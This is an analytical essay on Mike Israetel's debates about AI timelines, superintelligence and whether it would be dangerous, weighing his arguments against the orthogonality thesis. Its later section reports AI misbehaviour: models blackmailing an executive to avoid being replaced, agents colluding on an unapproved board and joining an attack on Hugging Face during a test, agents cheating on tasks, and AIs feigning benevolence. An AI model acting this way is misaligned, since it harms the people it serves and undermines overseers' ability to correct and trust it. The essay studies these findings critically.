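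The Machine Learning Street Talk notes for this segment cite METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. Such results persuade some people but not others. In January 2026 Scarfe said that AI was winning mathematics olympiads and that GPT-5.2 had apparently solved a problem from the mathematician Terence Tao's website. He was amazed by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but still called it automation, only as good as the person who specifies and supervises the work. AI has proved much harder theorems since then, so it does reason, if reasoning means reaching a new conclusion by steps that other people can check.

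Scarfe's point about supervision is more relevant to the "live learning" problem. Most models stop learning when their training ends. They can use what a user tells them during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the model. The start-up Noeri raised $110 million to build systems that keep learning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has quoted the company as saying that most AI is "trained once and then frozen".

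A frozen model could still be intelligent. Henry Molaison, a famous neuroscience patient, could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation and score above average on intelligence tests. His memory loss would have made it hard for him to do most jobs, however. A model's inability to keep learning matters most for Israetel's predictions about work, because experienced doctors and trainers owe much of their skill to what they have learned from their own cases.

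### The nerd who has never been to the gym

In his *Men's Health* interview with Ebenezer Samuel, released a week after the debate with Scarfe, Israetel seemed to argue the other side. In the remarks Calf Kicker quotes, he said that a person can picture a squat, imagine the knees moving and infer which way things go, while a lot of AI can't do this in any way that makes sense. He said it knows exercise only through logic and language, like "the biggest nerd that's never been to the gym" who has read every book on training. When Samuel asked whether he would take advice from such a nerd, Israetel said he would be careful about certain kinds of advice.

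His earlier remarks about GPT-4 were far warmer. Calfkicker's *BJJ black belt and fitness expert says he cried* traces them to a podcast appearance but doesn't name the show. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so he made them between then and the *Men's Health* interview. Israetel said his conversations with the model had moved him to "literal tears", and that he believes, both logically and spiritually, that people are building God "in the literal sense". In one conversation he told GPT-4 what he thought it would need before anyone could call it conscious, and it agreed. He also told it he couldn't wait for it to have a robot body so he could hug it.

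GPT-4's agreement is very weak evidence. Companies train chatbots to be agreeable, and their answers about consciousness also depend on how the question is framed. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* reports research in which models attributed more consciousness to a system when researchers described that system as identical to the model being asked. Israetel had supplied the criteria, and he already thought of GPT-4 as kind and wise.

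His remarks conflict less than they seem to. He asked GPT-4 how close it was to being conscious, which implies that it wasn't there yet, and he spoke of "building" God, which also describes unfinished work. Since he expects AI to be coaching people within a few years, he evidently thinks it can learn what it lacks. This fits what he said to Scarfe. If bodily experience is only signals from neurons, an AI that has never squatted is missing data that video, sensors or a robot body could supply. Scarfe thinks the missing part may be something that no amount of data can replace.

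Still, the *Men's Health* interview supports Scarfe's position more than Israetel did in the clip. Israetel knows squatting better than any other subject, and he noticed at once that fluent text about it could hide a poor grasp of the movement. When he judged GPT-4's wisdom and how close it was to consciousness, he took its fluent text at face value, though he has no such expertise in those subjects and mistakes there are much harder to spot.

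## When superintelligence will come and whether it will be dangerous

Israetel wants people to let AI guide more and more of their decisions because he expects it to become far wiser than they are soon. He later said he had told Lonsdale in 2025 that superintelligence could come as early as 2026. His December 2025 discussion on Machine Learning Street Talk began with six minutes on timelines and definitions.

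Israetel put the forecast in writing in a February 2026 post on X, calling superintelligence likely in 2026 and almost certain in 2027. Shapira read the post aloud in their second debate. Israetel also defined the term, so the forecast can be checked. He wrote that a superintelligence can do many important kinds of computer work, in fields like science, maths, engineering and biology, orders of magnitude faster than a person and at a quality "comparable or above" a person's. The result would be invention, and changes to industry and daily life, at rates "radically beyond our current base".

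That standard is lower than the usual one. A machine no cleverer than a good engineer could meet it by working a thousand times faster, and Israetel used the phrase "narrow ASI" in the same post. In the debate he said that anyone shown GPT-5.5 in 2021 would have called it superintelligent. He also gave Shapira a longer list of dates.

| When | What Israetel expects |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | AI inventions start coming fast enough to shock people |
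| 2027 | AI finds drugs that lengthen life and rethinks the microprocessor |
| 2028 | AI in data centres is superintelligent by almost every measure |
| 2030 | Robots work in factories and homes |
| Early to mid 2030s | AI could kill nearly everyone, but would lose the people who keep it running |
| 2031 to 2041 | AI could run its own mines, factories and power supply |
| 2040 | Many people live as uploads |

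The gap between 2028 and the 2030s comes from Israetel's view that "atoms are harder than bits". An AI in a data centre can improve quickly, but physical work such as mining lithium takes longer.

### How the forecast looks in December 2026

AI has progressed in mathematics much as Israetel said it would. In the spring he pointed to mathematicians who needed days or weeks to check GPT-5.5's proofs of old problems, such as those left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI has since proved harder theorems. It has advanced nearly as fast in software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. In these two fields AI has the speed and quality that Israetel's definition requires.

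Less evidence supports the second half of the definition, about industry and daily life. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years, and an industrial revolution should eventually raise it.

What Israetel predicted may just arrive late. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* explains why the gap between human-level AI and its wide use could be short or long. Companies adopt computers slowly because they need specialists to install them and train the staff, but a capable enough AI could do that work itself. Regulation is the main reason to expect a longer gap, and it most affects the medicines Israetel cares about. His forecast for 2026 is about half right, which is better than most forecasts made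 in early 2025, and his "almost certainly" prediction for 2027 is still undecided.

People who use stricter definitions mostly think even AGI is still to come. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Shapira he expected it in 2029, with superintelligence only months later. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and has a reason to sound excited, told an interviewer he was confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. These dates are all fairly close to Israetel's, and the forecasters disagree with him more about what has already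 happened.

The February post's definition requires a superintelligence to be fast and good at its work, but not wise. Yet when Israetel explains why superintelligence won't hurt anyone, he describes a calm and wise system that has read every book and thinks billions of years ahead. If systems that meet the definition arrive years before one like that, his argument gives little reason to expect safety in the years between.

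### The argument from wisdom

Machine Learning Street Talk spent almost half an hour on benevolence, agency and the "Kill All Humans" fallacy (its chapter list's term), and its notes for that stretch cite Shapira's first debate with Israetel. Israetel made his case most fully in their second debate. He argued that great intelligence brings wisdom and self-control, and that even a selfish superintelligence would do better by cooperating, two arguments he tends not to separate.

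Israetel's argument from wisdom starts with Claude and ChatGPT, which he thinks are already kinder than almost any person because AI companies have taken the best of humanity and left out the worst. He says you wouldn't expect an unusually kind man to open concentration camps if you made him king. When Shapira said the companies were summoning a demon, Israetel corrected "summoning" to "designing". But he agreed that researchers have barely begun to understand what goes on inside the models.

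He also conceded that a superintelligence with bad motives would "fake it like it loves all of us until the very end," which weakens this starting point. If he is right, good manners stop being evidence of good motives once an AI is superintelligent, which is when its motives matter most. He can fairly reply that today's models aren't capable of a deception that long, but then their kindness is evidence only about today's models, not about a superintelligence.

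Israetel then argues that a superintelligence will be able to inspect and rewrite itself, so it won't stay stuck with a stupid goal. The stock example of such a goal is Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips. Israetel points out that ChatGPT can already explain why this would be absurd. He also uses himself as an example. When he is thirsty in a customs line and sees a drinking fountain on the other side, he doesn't run for it and risk getting shot. People have strong drives that their brains can override, and he expects a superintelligence to have far more self-control.

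But the man in the customs line still wants water. He waits because he could never drink again if the guards shot him. His intelligence makes him better at getting what he wants, and a paperclip-making AI with the same patience would wait until no one was guarding it. Israetel's other example, a Buddhist monk who burns himself to death without moving, does show someone completely overruling a basic drive. But the monk does so for something he values more, and the example doesn't show what an AI would value more.

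This is the standard objection, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI's ability to rewrite its own goals doesn't obviously help, because it would judge any rewrite by its current goals. An AI that wanted paperclips would have a reason to keep that goal, since abandoning it would lead to fewer paperclips.

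Shapira compared an AI to a car, in which the engine finds ways to reach any destination and the steering picks one. A better engine doesn't improve the steering. He then imagined a company flipping one minus sign in the code for the AI's goals. Israetel granted that the "underlying wisdom" in such a system doesn't choose its goals, which is most of what the orthogonality thesis says. But he said the AI would know what people had intended, notice the error and ask, "Did you mean to do that?" It probably would know, but whether it would ask depends on whether its goals make it care what people intended.

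Something like Shapira's flipped sign happened in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were training a version of GPT-2 on human ratings and a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had marked sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce it, and the researchers found out only when they woke up. The case doesn't refute Israetel, because GPT-2 was far too weak to detect the error, but it shows that professionals can miss this kind of mistake.

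Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a guest on Clearer Thinking in October 2025, worries that training can leave an AI with drives that nobody chose, a problem harder to spot than a bug. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Diet soda, which Israetel defended to Harbinger, illustrates it. People evolved a taste for sweetness because it helped them find calories. Once they were clever enough, they made drinks that satisfy the taste with no calories, and they don't care that this defeats the taste's original purpose.

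Liron Shapira's worry draws on his interview with Steven Byrnes, a physicist who, according to Shapira, has worked on AGI safety since 2021. Language models get much of their decency from imitating people, but Byrnes expects a later kind of AI that chooses its actions by their results. Shapira's list of topics for the interview includes why to expect "ruthless sociopathic ASI". If Byrnes is right, Claude's kindness is poor evidence about the AIs that would replace it. At least one veteran AI researcher sides with Israetel, though. Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest" on the same show and compared alignment to good parenting.

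### The argument that cooperation pays

Israetel thinks his case holds even if a superintelligence is Machiavellian and cares only about its own survival. For years, he says, it will depend on people to run power stations and mine the metals in its chips, so killing them would be suicide. He adds that it will be weakest when it first appears, so attacking early would be a mistake. Both points seem right, but they are reasons to expect an AI to wait before attacking, and by his own dates that wait would end between 2031 and 2041.

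For the period after that, he turned to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why a country that is better at everything still gains from trade. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 chairs in a day, and a person can make one chip or ten chairs. The AI gives up one chip for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. At any price between those two, both gain if the person makes chairs and trades them for the AI's chips.

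Shapira objected that Ricardo's argument leaves out the option of taking the island. If the land and energy that keep one person alive could run another machine that makes 1,000 chairs a day, the AI would do better by taking them. Horses had a comparative advantage in something even after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Israetel replied that conquest also uses resources, and that an AI could get far more energy from another star. But he accepted that what people could offer in trade would be "very tiny" by 2040.

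He has a similar account of morality. Moral feelings, he says, evolved because cooperation usually pays, so a mind that understands game theory better than people do will have a deeper morality than theirs. Game theorists do have a result like this, and it comes with a condition. Take two players who each get 3 points a round if they cooperate. Either can cheat for 5 points once, after which the other stops cooperating and both get 1 point a round. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

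3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.5. The threat of retaliation does all the work here. If the victim can't hit back, the cheat gets 5 points every round, and no value of δ makes cooperation pay.

Shapira made much the same argument, that people are decent partly because they need each other and have to sleep. Israetel objected that Stalin had to sleep too and still killed whomever he liked for decades, then noticed that he was "supporting your point here, Liron". He also said that a clever psychopath would become a chief executive because murder isn't lucrative, which is true in a country with police. Like Shapira, he made good behavior depend on needing others, concluding that a superintelligence almost certainly won't try to kill people as long as they are of some marginal use to it.

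Israetel's remaining argument, and the one he seems to like best, is that a superintelligence would be curious about us. He argues that a mind that wants to survive for billions of years, perhaps among aliens, needs to understand complicated things, and Earth is the most complicated thing in the solar system. Since the hardest test of understanding a complex system is improving it, and destroying it takes almost no knowledge, the AI would study people and help them flourish. Shapira answered that an AI would see Earth as a hard drive, which could hold any number of things besides what is on it now.

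Curiosity would give an AI a reason to keep information about people, but not to keep them safe. Biologists are fascinated by mice but still kill them in experiments. Israetel himself said that once an AI had recorded Earth down to the atoms, it might well turn the planet into computer chips. He is relaxed about this because he expects people to have been uploaded by then, which should be much less reassuring to anyone who doubts that an upload is the same person.

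He said his P(doom) is near zero because there are so many of these arguments. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, he said, you multiply 1% by 1% by 1%, which for three arguments gives one in a million. But multiplying this way works only if the arguments fail independently, and several of his assume the same far-sighted, self-controlled mind. His 1% is an invented number, and so are the ones in this example. If there is a 5% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and each of three arguments would then have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is at least 0.05 × 0.5³, or about 0.6%. That is about 6,000 times higher than one in a million.

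### What AI agents have done so far

The notes to the Machine Learning Street Talk episode cite an experiment that bears on the argument from wisdom. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. When the models were told not to do it, they did it less often but didn't stop.

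The researchers built the scenario to leave few good options, and they put the affair next to the threat, where a model would probably take it as a hint. They knew of no real case like it. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it said it believed the situation was real (55%) than when it said it was in a test (6.5%). So the percentages don't measure how often an AI in actual use would do this, but they count against two of Israetel's premises, that companies reliably get the values they design for and that a model won't do what it knows is wrong.

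Later work was more favourable to the first of those. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test worked less well, because the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits. Good values can apparently be taught, but training can easily produce behaviour that only looks like good values.

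In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been talking on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test was scored. Israetel had told Shapira that a rogue AI would be hopelessly outnumbered, since one bad copy of Grok would have to fight every other Grok as well as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. But more than half of the agents in the Hugging Face case joined in, so copies of the same model are evidently not much of a check on each other. Rival systems might still have opposed them, since the agents all came from one company.

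Other results from 2026 give him more support. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan (2026), a security start-up, measures how often agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and the small Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. It is encouraging that a top model can behave so well. The differences between companies suggest that conduct depends a lot on how each one trains its models, and not on intelligence alone.

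### Misuse, regulation and China

Misuse, threats and capabilities took up three and a half minutes of Lonsdale's episode and about twenty minutes of the debate with Shapira. Earlier in that debate, Israetel said he was more worried about people controlling a superintelligence than about a superintelligence controlling itself. He isn't very worried about criminals, though. Early pessimists thought viruses would wreck the internet, but the security professionals won. He expects them to keep winning because governments and large companies will always have more computing power than a rogue, and because everyone will have their own AI to warn them about scams.

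Shapira thought the past was a poor guide. Good pay for honest work and the risk of prison used to keep most talented hackers on the defenders' side, but he argued that the talent is now in the software, available to whoever gets hold of it. He still allowed that defence might win on the internet itself. But in a May 2026 article reposted in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, International Monetary Fund staff warned that AI-assisted attacks could outpace defences and that extreme losses could strain financial firms.

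Israetel's best evidence was Claude Mythos, which he said was already fixing unknown flaws in major American infrastructure. Finding flaws has turned out to be easier than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list that found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the people responsible for the software but that were still awaiting repair.

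Biology is a worse problem for his argument. He told Shapira that an AI could kill most of humanity with an airborne virus but wouldn't, because it would die too once nobody was left to run the data centres. That wouldn't deter a human terrorist who wants to die. Defenders with better AI could design a vaccine quickly, but they would then have to manufacture it and vaccinate billions of people, and physical work is harder than computation for them too.

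Israetel trusts the companies to prevent this sort of accident because one would ruin them. Shapira asked whether he meant all of them, including the ones run by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and he said yes. Yet when he described how ChatGPT refuses to make pornography for him, he joked that it was "back to the Chinese models". One company's caution doesn't prevent much if customers can go elsewhere, which is the usual argument for rules that bind every company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for laws of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which would let the government block risky training.

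Machine Learning Street Talk has an eight-minute segment on regulation and China. In the spring debate, Shapira asked Israetel, who despises China's government, whether a Chinese breakthrough would be a disaster. Israetel said no, because American spies would steal the idea and China would need years to turn it into factories and weapons. He added that Chinese laboratories mostly copy and were at least six months behind. They were still some months behind in December 2026, but the remark about copying is unfair. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models that researchers elsewhere soon adopted.

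He argues more broadly that no company or country can keep a lead for long, because ideas and models leak. In the spring he counted four American companies close enough that nobody could say who was ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI or one government will take over the world. By the same reasoning, anything dangerous a leading model can do will be available to many more people within a year or so, including those who would use a virus as a weapon.
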